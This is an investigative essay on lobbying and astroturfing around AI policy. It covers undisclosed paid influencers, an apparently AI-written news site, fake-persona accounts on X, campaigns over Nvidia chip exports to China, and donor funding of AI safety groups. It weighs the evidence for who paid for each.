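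The sample script for the later phase was much blunter. The speaker said she had "just learned" about China's efforts to overtake the United States in AI, worried that China might get personal data from her and her children and take American jobs, and declared herself "Team USA". A mother who read this aloud would be presenting a funder's talking point as something she had found out for herself.

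The worry about data is also a weak reason to care who wins the AI race. A Chinese company can collect an American child's data if the child uses its app, whichever country has the best AI. A privacy law would address the problem more directly than developing AI faster.

Build American AI's briefing document described the group's existing audience as "left-leaning female lifestyle and family". The group now wanted left-leaning political commentators, business and technology figures, and men who post about lifestyle. SM4 also approached right-leaning creators, according to a short summary of the WIRED story in Elektrine's *The Bad Place*. The document doesn't explain why the group wanted left-leaning audiences, but a plausible reason is that those audiences would be suspicious of the same message from a Republican consultant or a venture capitalist.

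There is good evidence for the first three of the five links from payment to policy. Lorenz had the offer, the script and the agency's description of its purpose. Linke and Madson both labelled their videos as advertisements without naming Build American AI. The evidence is limited because both videos come from the gentler phase. It isn't clear how many creators accepted $5,000 to talk about China, or how closely they followed the script.

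It's also unclear who decided to leave out the sponsor's name, because neither Linke nor Madson replied to WIRED. The group probably didn't generally forbid ads from naming it, since the one labelled ad Model Republic found named it.

The agency told Lorenz that it reported directly to Josh Vlasto, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Vlasto co-leads Leading the Future, which must name its donors by law, but the client for the videos was Build American AI, which doesn't have to. If the agency was right, Vlasto was supervising work for both groups.

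### What the videos may have reached

Build American AI also bought ordinary online ads that asked people to help the American AI industry "beat China" by leaving their contact details. Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* estimated from Google and Meta data that these ads had cost $500,000 to $600,000 by the start of March and had 10 to 12 million views.

The group described the more than 500,000 people on its list as "grassroots" supporters. If nearly all of them came from the ads, each name cost a little over a dollar. Some of the ads said that "Congress must act now" or called for a national standard without explaining what it would contain, so they could have attracted people who wanted more regulation. Brad Carson, who co-leads the rival Public First Action and has an interest in belittling the list, called it "vaporware". Still, a legislator told of half a million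 supporters would want to know that many of them only filled in a form.

The ads cost about five cents a view. At that price, $5,000 would buy 100,000 views, as many as a video would get if about a quarter of Madson's followers watched it once. Follower counts overstate a video's audience because platforms don't show every post to all of an account's followers. A trusted creator may persuade viewers who would ignore an ad. The influencer campaign could have reached a large audience, but its actual reach is unknown because nobody has published view counts for the paid videos. Nobody has measured whether the campaign made viewers more worried about China.

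### The Wire by Acutus

In April 2026, a reporter named Michael Chen emailed Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode to ask for comment on a Tennessee AI bill. Chen was writing for The Wire by Acutus, a news site launched the previous December. He gave the article's slanted title in advance and would accept only written answers. Calvin forwarded the email to Johnston, who concluded in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that Chen was almost certainly software.

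Acutus had published 94 articles in less than four months, with no bylines or named editors. Johnston ran all of them through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It classified 69 percent as entirely AI-generated, 28 percent as partly AI-generated, and the remaining three articles as human-written.

Detection programs make mistakes, but the site's own code supports the result. The files that visitors' browsers downloaded included an editing form with a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and a box for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask. Acutus also left its production records public. An automated reviewer had marked 42 of the 94 stories as needing revision, and the site published them anyway. Whoever handled the reviewer's objections to a story typically finished in 44 seconds and published it 10 seconds later.

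Real people answered the software's questions. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, wrote on LinkedIn that he was pleased to share his thoughts with "a production of a number of independent journalists".

Johnston therefore had strong evidence that Acutus misled its sources and readers about who wrote its articles, but much less evidence about who was paying.

Johnston's main lead was Patrick Hynes, president of Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm. Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to Acutus, and Hynes had written one of them and reposted another. Acutus had also quoted Hynes as an outside source praising New Hampshire's governor for "cutting red tape" on housing. Novus lists the state's home builders' association as a client.

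PhRMA, the drug manufacturers' lobby, is another Novus client. Acutus attacked pharmacy benefit managers, the middlemen who run prescription insurance, ten days before President Trump signed a reform of their business that PhRMA had sought. Johnston judged that more than a third of the site's articles read like paid advocacy for interests including crypto, natural gas and several Republican Senate campaigns.

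The overlap with Novus's clients makes it likely that the firm was involved, but doesn't prove that Novus owned or ran the site. Novus could have been one customer of a service someone else ran. Johnston presents no contract or ownership record that would settle this.

Novus's published client list includes Targeted Victory, a consulting firm whose chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-leads Leading the Future. Nathan Leamer, who directs Build American AI, also runs another group with ties to the firm, according to Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*. These people clearly know each other. But Targeted Victory has other clients, and Novus may have worked for it on something unrelated to AI. Futurism's *Pressing Matter* reasonably described the connection as "not a smoking gun".

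Fourteen of the 94 articles (about 15 percent) were about AI. They criticised Anthropic, objected to AI laws in both Democratic and Republican states, and blamed journalists and activists for violence against OpenAI. People connected with Leading the Future were making similar arguments. This similarity fits Johnston's theory, but the opinions were common enough that a site could have published them without the network's money.

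Leading the Future then confirmed part of the story in a post quoted by the newsletter Obsolete. It denied using Acutus or having heard of it before Johnston's article, but said that apparently "a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge" and that the vendor no longer worked for the organisation.

| Step | Evidence | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Software wrote most of the articles | Detection results, site code and production records | Documented |
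| "Michael Chen" was software | No trace of the reporter, and code for an AI interviewer | Very likely |
| Novus ran Acutus | Hynes's posts and quotation, and articles that suited Novus's clients | Inferred |
| Novus worked for Targeted Victory | Novus's own client list | Documented |
| Targeted Victory's chief executive co-leads Leading the Future | Public role | Documented |
| A Leading the Future vendor used Acutus | Leading the Future's reply | Admitted, with the word "appears" |
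| Leading the Future's money paid for Acutus articles | The vendor's role and the articles' subjects | Inferred |

The admission makes the last step more plausible but doesn't prove it. Leading the Future didn't name the vendor or say what the vendor had used Acutus for. Novus is an obvious candidate. Targeted Victory is less likely, because Moffatt kept leading the super PAC after it dismissed the vendor. The vendor may have billed Leading the Future for articles on AI or used the site for somebody else.

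Campaigners and commentators have made stronger claims than Johnston did. The Tech Oversight Project announced that Leading the Future "was behind" the site, and Obsolete wrote that Johnston had caught Build American AI paying the contractor. Johnston was more careful, writing "appears to be funding it" in his headline. No invoice or payment record has since confirmed the funding.

Acutus seems to have had very few readers, whether or not the money came from Leading the Future. Four posts on X is a tiny number for 94 articles, and searches found almost nothing about the site elsewhere. A reader who commented under Johnston's article called Acutus "largely inconsequential", which seems right judging by its audience.

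Acutus may not have depended on human readers, however. It offered its articles free to other publishers, and its operators made them easy for AI companies' programs to collect. A chatbot that picked up an article might repeat the article's claims to people who had never visited the site. That would be an inexpensive way to spread a message, but Johnston doesn't report that any publisher ran the articles or that any chatbot repeated their claims.

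The software could also drive away a business's customers just by emailing them, even if nobody read the resulting article. John Sherman, a former broadcaster who warns about AI, had suggested on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the danger. Acutus emailed every organisation on the client list of his unrelated video business to ask whether they would keep working with him, then named the organisations in an article.

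The site stopped publishing after Johnston's report. It was still online in August, with no new articles, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026).

### The anonymous accounts on X

Lorenz and Johnston next worked together on a group of anonymous accounts. Two seemed to be on opposite sides of the argument about AI. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who warn about the technology, while "John Doomer" posed as an extreme opponent of it.

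According to the part of their report that Obsolete reprints, one John Doomer post paired a picture of an assault rifle with the phrase "we don't call 911". Another compared Sam Altman to a caterpillar that kills insects and wears their body parts as armour. The account also boasted about mailing dryer lint to technology companies to sabotage the cooling in their data centres.

Two weeks after the rifle post, someone attacked Altman's home with a Molotov cocktail. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that industry figures, including OpenAI's Chris Lehane, blamed incendiary language from "doomers". No published reporting connects the attacker with the John Doomer account. John Doomer was an invented critic, so the account's posts are not evidence of how AI's real critics talk.

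Build American AI admitted in early June that one of its outside vendors was behind several of the accounts with false identities, Transformer reported. This makes the evidence stronger than it is for Acutus, where Leading the Future acknowledged only that a vendor had used somebody's platform.

The admission doesn't establish whether Build American AI ordered or approved the posts. The vendor might have invented John Doomer without asking. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, wrote in *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* that the content was spreading almost entirely through Leading the Future's affiliates, and that Vlasto and the OpenAI executive Jason Kwon were among those who amplified it. The material included memes that used pictures of people with Down syndrome to ridicule the industry's critics. Amplifying the content doesn't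 prove that Vlasto or Kwon knew who ran the accounts.

John Doomer may have begun as a parody. The dryer lint and the caterpillar are hard to take seriously, and readers who got the joke wouldn't have thought that real campaigners mail lint to data centres. The rifle is harder to excuse as satire. Even readers who got the joke would not have known that it came from an industry group's contractor.

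Within about six weeks, the network twice blamed an outside vendor. Both explanations may be true. The broadband companies' net neutrality campaign also went wrong while contractors were running it. But a client that gives contractors wide discretion and doesn't ask how they get results can benefit from deception without ordering it. The contracts and instructions would show whether that happened here, but neither organisation has published them.

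The evidence is weaker for a later wave of attacks. In September a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Accounts on X then accused those who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argued that industry insiders and political groups were promoting the accusation. Much of that promotion was public, and many of the people repeating the accusation may have believed it. Johnston conceded that well-funded groups are also working to spread warnings about AI.

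### OpenAI's money and its president's

OpenAI told WIRED that it had "not provided funding or any other support" to Leading the Future or Build American AI. On 1 June it repeated part of this denial in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), stating that it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign. It also denied directing Leading the Future or having "visibility into their operations". It added that groups campaigning on AI should be honest about whom they represent and avoid astroturfing, or making a paid campaign look like a spontaneous popular movement.

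Palantir, the data company that supplies the military, also denied giving direct support, according to Elektrine. Its connection to the network seems to be personal. Transformer reported that Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of Leading the Future's original backers.

Federal records are consistent with OpenAI's denial. They show that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna each gave Leading the Future $12.5 million in their own names in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*.

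Brockman, OpenAI's president, needs the company's authority to spend its money, but he can give away his own without asking anyone there, and colleagues who dislike Leading the Future can't stop him. This matters when deciding whether OpenAI, as an organisation, chose to pay for the influencers or the X accounts. It matters much less for judging his motive, because he stands to gain from rules that suit OpenAI whichever bank account he uses. According to Obsolete, Brockman told WIRED in February that his political donations served the company's founding mission.

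The New York Times reporter Teddy Schleifer, also quoted there, says this arrangement benefits companies because they can take credit for an executive's donation if it proves useful and call it private if it becomes embarrassing.

OpenAI's spokesperson later told Transformer that neither the company nor the Brockmans had "donated to or been involved with" Build American AI. This can be literally true even if some of the Brockmans' money reached the group through Leading the Future. By the end of 2025, Leading the Future had given Build American AI $500,000, according to Transformer, and the couple had supplied a large share of the money Leading the Future had raised. Outsiders can't tell how much of Build American AI's budget the $500,000 covered.

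The most awkward evidence for OpenAI came from Leamer, who was inside the network. On 3 May, he texted Transformer that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say" but dealt directly with Moffatt and Vlasto, who ran Leading the Future and passed money to his group.

Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made its decisions. Leamer may have been treating Brockman's donation as OpenAI's, as many people in Washington do. Leamer said he wasn't the person the funders talked to. His messages are better evidence of how the network's staff saw OpenAI than of where the money came from, and they don't outweigh the company's explicit denial of payment.

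OpenAI's position on influence is less convincing. Lehane has acknowledged advising on the network's creation, but says he has no current role. He told one outlet that OpenAI wasn't "so much into the tactics". People in AI policy circles believe that he chose Vlasto to co-lead the network. Transformer asked OpenAI and Leading the Future about this, and neither denied it.

OpenAI's denial also seems to have had little effect on how Congress views the network. According to Obsolete, Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. If he is right, the network's positions carry OpenAI's authority in those offices whether or not the company agrees with them.

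In 2025 Leading the Future and Build American AI spent $10 million on a campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws. In May 2026, OpenAI employees complained to Lehane about the super PAC and about the company's support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI developers from liability. OpenAI withdrew its support for that bill and endorsed a stricter one, SB 315. Build American AI soon endorsed SB 315 too, but criticised its requirement for outside audits. Leading the Future backed New York's RAISE Act after spending millions against the act's co-author, Alex Bores.

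The order of events suggests that OpenAI's preferences influence the network somewhat. But Build American AI endorsed SB 315 after it had passed the legislature, when opposing it would have achieved little, and a separate group backed by Andreessen Horowitz opposed both laws. Leading the Future also kept funding candidates who were against strict AI rules.

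## The race argument for and against selling chips to China

Politicians and companies that want the United States to beat China in AI disagree about whether American firms should sell China the chips it needs to compete. Supporters of export controls say the sales help Chinese laboratories catch up, while Nvidia says the sales keep China dependent on American technology. Both sides include companies with a lot of money at stake. Since late 2025, several social media campaigns with no named sponsor have promoted Nvidia's position.

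### Two ways to beat China

In late April 2026, Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, introduced a bill to stop American chips from strengthening China's military. "We are in an AI arms race with the Chinese Communist Party," he said in the announcement, *Banks Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). He added that the winner would "determine the future of global military superiority". Two other Republicans and three Democrats, including Elizabeth Warren, cosponsored the bill.

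Supporters of export controls argue that computing power is the scarcest thing a Chinese laboratory needs. Suppose an American laboratory trains a model on 100,000 chips in three months. A Chinese rival with 25,000 of the same chips would need about a year to do the same amount of computing, and by then the American laboratory could be finishing its fourth model. More efficient methods narrow the gap, as DeepSeek showed, but American laboratories can adopt those methods too once Chinese companies publish them.

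Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, also appealed to the national interest. In April he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Developers write AI software for particular chips, mostly Nvidia's. If Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, they will buy from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, which can use the income to develop better chips and eventually sell them abroad. On this view, selling to China slows Nvidia's Chinese rivals and keeps more of the world using American hardware.

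Some evidence supports Nvidia's argument. Jin and colleagues cite research suggesting that American restrictions encouraged China to replace foreign technology with its own. But they note that China had made technological self-reliance a national priority in its 13th Five-Year Plan, which began in 2016, six years before the main chip controls. Beijing would probably have backed Chinese chipmakers whatever Nvidia was allowed to sell.

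The two arguments also concern different competitors. Banks worried mainly about the Chinese companies and armed forces that use chips, and Huang about the Chinese companies that make them. Selling chips could help the users and hurt the makers, so both men could be right about the effects and still disagree about which effect matters more.

Nvidia's interest is obvious, but supporters of controls have interests too. Anthropic, whose chief executive has long called for tighter controls, competes with Chinese laboratories. Microsoft, which endorsed the House version of Banks's bill, buys large numbers of Nvidia chips and stands to gain if fewer go to Chinese customers. Two think tanks, the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies and the conservative American Compass, also supported the House bill.

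### What Washington allowed

The H20 was a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier export controls. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence to sell it, and Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge for inventory it could no longer sell. The administration changed its mind in July, after Huang met the president. The following month Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

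In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20 but a generation behind the company's best chips. He formally approved the sales on 14 January 2026. The chips had to pass through the United States on their way to China so that the US government could collect a 25 percent tariff.

Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, pressed his staff to speed up approvals of Nvidia H200 exports to China, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But in July he told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

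China was holding up deliveries as well. In August it let in the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent, deciding on import licences case by case, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Each company apparently had American permission to buy up to 100,000 of the chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. By then Chinese chipmakers had taken much of the market. China's restrictions are a problem for Nvidia's argument, because a government that turns away American chips can't be kept dependent on them. Huang's supporters could answer that four years of controls had taught Beijing not to rely on an American supplier.

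On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the chips to China after selling $2.4 billion worth. The United States had issued new export rules the day before. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes the licensing arrangement as a deal between Washington and Beijing whose future was now in doubt. Nvidia left Chinese data centre sales out of its next quarterly forecast (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026), so it evidently didn't expect to resume shipments soon. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

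### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress tried to limit the president's freedom to approve such sales. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before exporting them to China. The Senate added it to its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final law that December.

Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, after Trump's H200 announcement. The bill would give his committee and the Senate Banking Committee 30 days to review, and potentially block, a licence to export advanced chips, according to Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026). David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, opposed the bill.

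Mast's committee approved the bill in January 2026, though a China Economic Review headline, *US House passes bill to give Congress authority over Nvidia exports* (2026), wrongly attributed the vote to the whole House. Banks introduced his Senate version three months later.

Nvidia opposed the OVERWATCH Act openly. "One source in the government to enforce laws I think is plenty," Huang said, referring to the Commerce Department. He had also met Trump in December to discuss export controls. Lobbying reports reveal little about this kind of influence because they record how much a company spends, and a conversation with the president costs almost nothing. An executive who spends less than a fifth of his working time on lobbying doesn't have to register as a lobbyist.

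### Twelve accounts and one misspelling

On Thursday 15 January, the day after Trump formally approved the H200 sales, conservative commentators on X began attacking the OVERWATCH Act. Few people had paid the bill much attention until then. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* quotes posts from twelve accounts, all published within little more than a day. Together the accounts had about 9.2 million followers, though many people probably followed several of them.

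Most of the posts invoked the AI race to defend the president's power to sell chips to China. Brad Parscale, who once managed Trump's campaign, wrote that Democrats behind the bill "want America to lose the AI race against China". Laura Loomer called the bill "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight".

Some of the claims were false. One account said a "long list of degenerate Democrats" had sponsored the bill, but Mast is a Republican, as was every cosponsor at the time. Three posts warned that the Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries could gain power over chip sales. That is misleading at best, because Mast modelled the bill on a 1976 arms export law under which Congress must pass a resolution to stop a sale, and the president can veto it.

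Model Republic bases its case for coordination on the accounts' wording. Two accounts referred to "Democrats and their Deep State partners". Two also misspelled "AI" with a lowercase L in place of the capital I. The letters look almost identical on a screen, and people rarely make that mistake unless they are copying text. These exact matches are stronger evidence than the accounts' shared arguments. Eight accounts wrote about winning or losing the AI race and seven said the bill would strip Trump of power, but these are obvious things for a Trump supporter to say.

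Both matches involve an account called Not Jerome Powell, which posted at 5:30 that afternoon. Joey Mannarino had posted the misspelling three hours earlier, and Ryan Fournier had used the "Deep State" phrase at 4:09. Whoever runs Not Jerome Powell could have copied from both of them without seeing a script.

That wouldn't explain why so many accounts took up an obscure bill at once. Recent news might explain it, because Trump had just approved the sales and Mast's committee was due to vote the following Wednesday. Someone could also have sent around talking points that people repeated without being paid. The talking points didn't have to come from a company, because Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, opposed the bill too. He shared one of the posts with the comment "Correct".

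Model Republic also found that six of the accounts had apparent ties to earlier campaigns by a company called Influenceable. The Texas Tribune (2023) had reported that the company recruited young conservatives to promote films and political causes without disclosing the business relationship. Some of the ties are weak. Loomer, for instance, had praised a film that Influenceable promoted, but so had many conservatives with no connection to the company. The evidence is stronger for Wall Street Mav and Defiant L's. Both had acknowledged a paid partnership when they promoted another film, which shows that they sometimes take money for posts and sometimes disclose it.

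Nvidia, Influenceable and the nine accounts that Model Republic could contact didn't reply to its request. They had little time, because the request went out on Friday night and Mast was already repeating the findings on Saturday. Loomer has issued a strong general denial that anyone pays her for posts.

Mast wrote that "every so-called MAGA influencer being paid to push this garbage should be embarrassed", and accused them of copying Nvidia's talking points. The Daily Caller News Foundation, which quoted him, noted that no direct evidence linked the influencers to a paid campaign. Model Republic also acknowledged that there might not have been a paid campaign. The posts are good evidence that some of the influencers used shared text, but they do little to show who wrote it or whether anyone paid.

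### Following the links to Urban Legend

In November 2026 Model Republic published a second study, by Philip Dowdell, with much better evidence of payment. Dowdell followed the links in the posts instead of comparing their wording.

Influencers paid for sending readers to a website need a way to prove that the readers came from them. When someone clicked one of the shortened links Dowdell studied, the browser usually went first to an address at mycreator.studio, which recorded a code for the influencer and the campaign and then forwarded the reader to the article. This happened almost instantly, so the reader would be unlikely to notice it, but anyone who traced the link could see the extra stop.

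Dowdell connected mycreator.studio with Urban Legend, an influencer marketing firm that a former Trump administration official founded in 2020. In 2022, WIRED identified exc.to as another web address that Urban Legend used, and an influencer who confirmed working for the firm had posted exc.to links. Those links had been passing through mycreator.studio since 2021. Many mycreator.studio links also lead to pages whose addresses list "urban_legend" as the visitor's source. Dowdell found none that list another source without also listing Urban Legend.

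He found more than 8,000 posts with these links. Most had nothing to do with AI, but some belonged to at least two dozen AI-related campaigns, each promoting a different web page. More than 80 influencers took part in these campaigns over more than a year. Most of the posts didn't mention a sponsor.

The link evidence makes it very likely that these influencers had a business relationship with Urban Legend. A December 2023 copy of the firm's web code includes terms promising creators fees for "conversions", such as clicks, sign-ups or donations. Kaya Jones, an influencer who had posted more than a hundred of the tracked links, invited her followers to become paid influencers too and linked to Urban Legend's site.

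It is less certain that every influencer received money for every post. An influencer whose followers don't click may earn nothing, and the firm may have changed its terms since 2023. Dowdell calls the payments "likely", which seems right, perhaps a little cautious. Urban Legend declined to comment.

### Articles for sale

Some of the articles the influencers promoted also look like paid material. The website Trending Politics had filed four of its five promoted pieces as "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". Upward News, which sells "native editorial advertisements", published an unsigned article praising the sale of Nvidia chips to China, and Urban Legend created its first link to the article within two and a half hours of its publication. A third site, Lyceum, launched in June 2026. Every unsigned policy editorial it published in its first two months was part of an Urban Legend campaign. None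 of the three sites replied to Dowdell.

If someone paid for both the articles and the posts, readers saw a commentator they followed recommending what looked like independent journalism, without being told that either was paid for. A label on the article wouldn't have helped people who read only the post, and Amazeen and Wojdynski's experiment suggests that most readers miss such labels anyway.

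The quick link to the Upward News article suggests that Urban Legend knew the article was coming. But a publisher can pay to promote its own work, because clicks bring subscribers and advertising income. Upward News could have been Urban Legend's client, or somebody else could have paid them both.

### Who was the client?

A tracked link identifies the influencer, the marketing firm and the web page, but not the firm's client, so it can't show that Nvidia paid.

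Nvidia benefited from some of the campaigns. One promoted its letter in favour of open-weight AI, another shared an interview with Huang, and others defended chip sales to China. But the Trump administration and groups that support it also wanted the public to accept the sales. Several campaigns had connections with Innovation Council Action, a dark-money group linked to Sacks, and promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, the group's senior policy adviser. The group may have paid for that promotion, but the links to Schachtel's articles don't prove it, just as the links to Huang's interview don't prove that Nvidia paid.

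The mixture of messages makes a single client unlikely. Attacks on OpenAI and Anthropic for being "woke" were among the most common themes. If Nvidia were the client, it would have risked offending important customers, since it sells chips to the AI industry. Build American AI would have been attacking OpenAI, whose president helps fund its parent network. Three of the promoted articles were even cautious about AI or pro-safety. Urban Legend has many clients and sometimes runs campaigns that conflict with each other, so different groups probably paid for different articles.

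Other coverage made the findings sound more certain and more focused on Nvidia. Udinmwen (2026) dropped "likely" from the headline, *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export*, so someone who saw only the headline would think reporters had proved the payments. The page's title also linked the figure of more than 80 influencers to the H200 sales alone, though that figure covers all two dozen AI campaigns.

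Dowdell's article calls Huang Nvidia's former chief executive, which was correct when it appeared on 16 November. Nvidia had announced his resignation on 12 November. The board had accepted it the day before, and the company gave no reason, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Founder Jensen Huang Resigns as President, CEO and Board Member* (2026). Huang was still in charge when the most recent Urban Legend campaign on AI ended on 10 November.

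### Accounts that weren't people

A separate network used accounts with apparently invented owners. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* identified more than 400 of them on X, Bluesky and Reddit. Most posed as ordinary Americans, such as a nurse's aide and a pencil-sketch artist. The accounts had posted thousands of times since November 2025, mainly against export controls.

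The accounts insulted politicians of both parties who criticised chip sales. Their main target was Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who supports controls. Dozens of accounts replied to him more than a hundred times in total. In early November the Financial Times reported that US intelligence suspected a Chinese business executive close to Huang of being a spy. Dozens of the accounts defended him, six of them in nearly the same words.

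Tyler Johnston, who wrote the investigation, traced the network to an Israeli influence operation that says it has gone out of business. The same accounts had also supported other causes, including one side in Sudan's civil war, so they were probably working for several clients. Nvidia told Johnston it had recently learned of the accounts and had tried and failed to find out who was behind them.

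These accounts were more deceptive than Urban Legend's influencers, who are at least real people posting under names their followers know. But the evidence about who paid is just as incomplete. Nvidia had the most obvious motive, but an investor or another company that profits from chip sales could have had one too.

### What best explains the decisions

The January posts can't have influenced Trump's decision to allow the H200 sales, because he had announced it a month before. The Upward News article, which praised the decision, also came after it. At most, the campaigns could have helped protect the sales from Congress. The posts were aimed at House Republicans but had little success in Mast's committee, which approved the OVERWATCH Act within a week. Party leaders may have become more nervous about opposing Trump, but nobody has identified one who changed position because of the campaigns.

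Huang's access to the president is a better explanation. He met Trump shortly before the July 2025 decision on the H20 and again in the month of the H200 announcement, and Technopolis News reports that the two men brokered the H200 arrangement. Sales then stopped within a week of his resignation. The timing fits, but the new export rules also came out four days after Nvidia announced his departure, and the spying allegations had made any sale to China harder to defend. Trump's adviser Sacks also favoured the sales, so Huang may have been repeating advice the president was already getting.

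Trade bargaining probably mattered too, especially for the H20. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the administration had allowed those sales as part of a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. Bargaining is a less convincing explanation for the H200, because Beijing kept most of those chips out for months, which it would have had little reason to do if it had bargained hard for them. Still, it may have wanted the option to buy them, or wanted American controls to look negotiable, without wanting its companies to depend on Nvidia.

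Both arrangements also brought the government money, which gave Trump a simpler reason to agree. A 25 percent tariff on $2.4 billion of chips would come to $600 million. Huang could offer Trump, in person, a policy to present as both a win over China and a source of revenue, so the influencers would have added very little.

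## Money behind AI safety advocacy

In November 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that somebody had manufactured America's distrust of AI. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organisations on which a few rich donors had spent $1 billion. Sacks had AI investments, so he had an interest in saying this. But reporters have made much the same accusation against American Edge and Leading the Future, and his should be judged by the same standard.

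Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict AI rules or a halt to advanced models. She traces much of their money to a small circle of donors:

- Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook
- Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee
- Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum
- Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX

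She connects them through effective altruism, a movement that urges people to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. Many of its members consider advanced AI a threat to human survival.

The charge is most serious when it is that seemingly independent groups share a funder. A senator might have an AI adviser on a fellowship from the Horizon Institute, hear testimony from experts at the think tanks RAND and CSET, and then read an article by a reporter whose salary comes from the Tarbell Center. Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, has funded all four organisations, but the senator would think that several separate groups had come to worry about AI. Bertrand and colleagues feared that officials would likewise mistake charities with corporate grants for independent sources.

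Sacks had much weaker evidence that the money influenced public opinion. He cited polling in which 83 percent of respondents in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in many ways unrelated to Open Philanthropy, including press freedom. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people's concerns are cheating, bias and jobs, "not the ones the billionaires talk about".

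The accusation has since become government rhetoric. In September 2026 the Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and added that the country would stay "AI DOMINANT" (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Safety groups had already called similar allegations from Sacks and OpenAI's Jason Kwon an attempt to intimidate critics (Zeff, 2025, *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*).

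### Grants to researchers and think tanks

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, October 2023) describes much of the network and is the source for most of the sums below. The last sum comes from *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

| Recipient | Grants from Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | $30 million in 2017 |
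| CSET | $55 million before its launch in 2019, and $42 million in 2021 |
| Horizon's first fellows | Nearly $3 million in 2022 |
| Center for AI Safety, which organised a 2023 letter on the risk of extinction | $5.2 million in late 2022 |
| RAND | $5.5 million for AI and $10 million for biosecurity in spring 2023 |
| Redwood Research, which studies AI safety | $36 million in November 2025 |

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has grown quickly and was on track to give away $2 billion across all causes in 2026. Its staff wrote in a recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that about $1 billion of AI grants that year would come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Sacks's figure of $1 billion now looks low, since it covered several donors over many years.

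Much of this money pays for technical research rather than persuasion. Some of it is easy to count twice because funders give to other funders, a problem the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* notes about its own totals.

In a call for more donors, Coefficient Giving acknowledged that it and Good Ventures supplied "a concentrated share" of philanthropic money for AI safety. It added that many of its main grantees want less than half of their funding to come from any one source.

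Open Philanthropy published these grants on its website, so they weren't dark money. But people listening to a grantee might still not have known who funded it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden White House's AI principles, told Politico that "it's all kind of hidden".

The case closest to secrecy involves Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist and well-known effective altruist. In April 2023 he emailed members of the Omidyar Network a plan to require licences for advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. He asked the recipients to keep the document "off the public internet". RAND said this was because the plan wasn't final, and that the Open Philanthropy grants had no bearing on its recommendations. The first of those grants came in the same month as the email, but Alstott's views probably didn't depend on it. The foundation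 seems to have funded him because he already agreed with it.

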